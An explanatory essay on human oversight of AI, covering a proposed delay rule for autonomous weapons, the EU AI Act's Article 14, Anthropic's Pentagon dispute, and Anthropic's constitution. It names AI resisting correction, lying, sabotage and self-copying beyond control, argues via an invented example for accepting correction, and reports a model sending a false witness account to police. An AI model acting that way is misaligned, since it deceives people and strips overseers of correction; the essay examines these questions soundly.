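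In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a firmer rule. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to urgent defence. The group justifies the rule as risk management, arguing that trained models are harder to predict than older systems such as the Patriot. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, may do badly in Germany. The group also points out that autonomy is most useful to an army when events move fast or communications fail, which is when people are least able to catch its errors.

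These are good reasons to restrict where armies use such models, but a five-second delay may achieve little. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute and still accepted the computer's classification. An operator who can only confirm what the screen shows will be recorded as approving the attack but won't make it much safer. The argument for the delay also rests on risk, so it would no longer apply to any weapon that proved safer without the delay.

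### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. The aim of oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". This is the safety argument with a broad definition of harm, which covers unfair discrimination as well as physical injury. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

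Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. When software identifies someone remotely by face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

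Awareness may not be enough, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with programmers who had been warned about an automatic check's limits. A second person also helps less when both people check the same blurred photograph. Green's criticism that requiring oversight can make a bad tool look acceptable therefore applies to Article 14 unless somebody measures how many errors the overseers catch.

Employers and other organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use and notify its provider and the authorities. The organisation, not the employee overseeing the system, pays the fines for breaking these rules, which makes it harder to blame her for failures she had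 little power to prevent.

A separate provision of the Act covers accountability to the people affected. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right even if a recruiter had barely looked at the system's ranking of applicants.

If the software were shown to be fairer and more accurate than recruiters, the aim stated in Article 14 would give an employer little reason to have someone review every ranking, because the reviewer might add more errors than she removed. The Act leaves some room for less review, since oversight has to be proportionate to the risk and the European Commission can take a use off the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk. The right to an explanation would keep its purpose, because an applicant may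 want to know why an accurate system ranked her last. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act separates the two aims more sharply by making a company responsible for the driving without requiring anyone in the car to watch the road.

The EU's oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until the duties apply, there will be little evidence of how well they work.

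### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

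Anthropic gives different reasons for the two restrictions. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but objects to autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic's refusal to allow its AI in such weapons therefore depends on the safety argument, and its stated reason would no longer apply if a model demonstrably chose targets more safely than soldiers. Its objection to domestic surveillance would remain, because a more reliable system could spy on more people.

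The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. On this view, the government should decide which lawful uses are worth the risk. This is a claim about authority, so it does not depend on how safe the machine is. It is partly related to accountability, because voters can remove a government and Congress can question its officials, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's managers.

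But a person responsible for a risk needs to understand it, and the developer may know more than a general about how its model fails. If Anthropic had cared only about avoiding blame, it could have supplied the model and warned the army of the risk. On Sparrow's view, that would have passed responsibility to the army. Anthropic's refusal to supply the model makes more sense as an attempt to prevent harm.

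Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which rejected the retaliation claim and considered Hegseth's decision reasonable. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the case.

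Katsas cited Hegseth's warning that military operations could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This is also a safety argument, but it concerns the harm caused when a system stops wrongly, as with a ship's missile defences. The warning is strongest against a model that might stop mid-mission and weaker against a restriction that planners know about from the start, since they can choose another system for that task. The two rulings decided how the government may treat a supplier, not whether AI can safely choose targets.

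### Why Anthropic asks Claude to accept oversight

Anthropic also wants Claude itself to support human control. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the values and character it wants Claude to have. In it, the company asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, for example by lying, sabotaging work or copying itself to computers outside Anthropic's control. Claude may still disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. The behavior Anthropic asks for is close to what Soares and colleagues call corrigibility.

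Anthropic's main reason for keeping humans in control is that training is imperfect. A model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without detecting them, so people must be able to find and correct such faults before they do serious damage. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with good values might occasionally do better by resisting correction, but it accepts this drawback because nobody can yet reliably verify a model's values.

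In an invented example, 95 out of 100 models have good values and 5 have bad ones, but nobody can tell which. If every model accepts correction, each good one loses 1 unit of value through people's mistakes, for a total of 95. If every model resists when it is confident, each bad one does 1,000 units of harm, for a total of 5,000. Accepting correction is therefore a much better policy overall, even though each good model would do better by resisting. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Claude is supposed to accept correction even when it is confident that it is right, because an overconfident model would be confident too.

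A second reason is closer to accountability. The constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on Claude's oversight because current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not because the company has any special wisdom. A model that chose a different overseer would already be acting dangerously. Anthropic could also hardly answer for a model it could no longer correct.

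If Claude became demonstrably safer than the people who oversee it, the safety argument would be much weaker, and Anthropic says it expects to allow AI more autonomy as trust grows. But researchers would need some way to check Claude's values directly, because a good test record would not be enough to demonstrate that it was safer. The accountability argument would still apply for as long as the law held Anthropic responsible for Claude.

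A written constitution also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The Anthropic model that sent a false witness account to the police in July 2026 did so six months after the company published its constitution. Somebody at Anthropic still had to be able to stop the model and explain the mistake.
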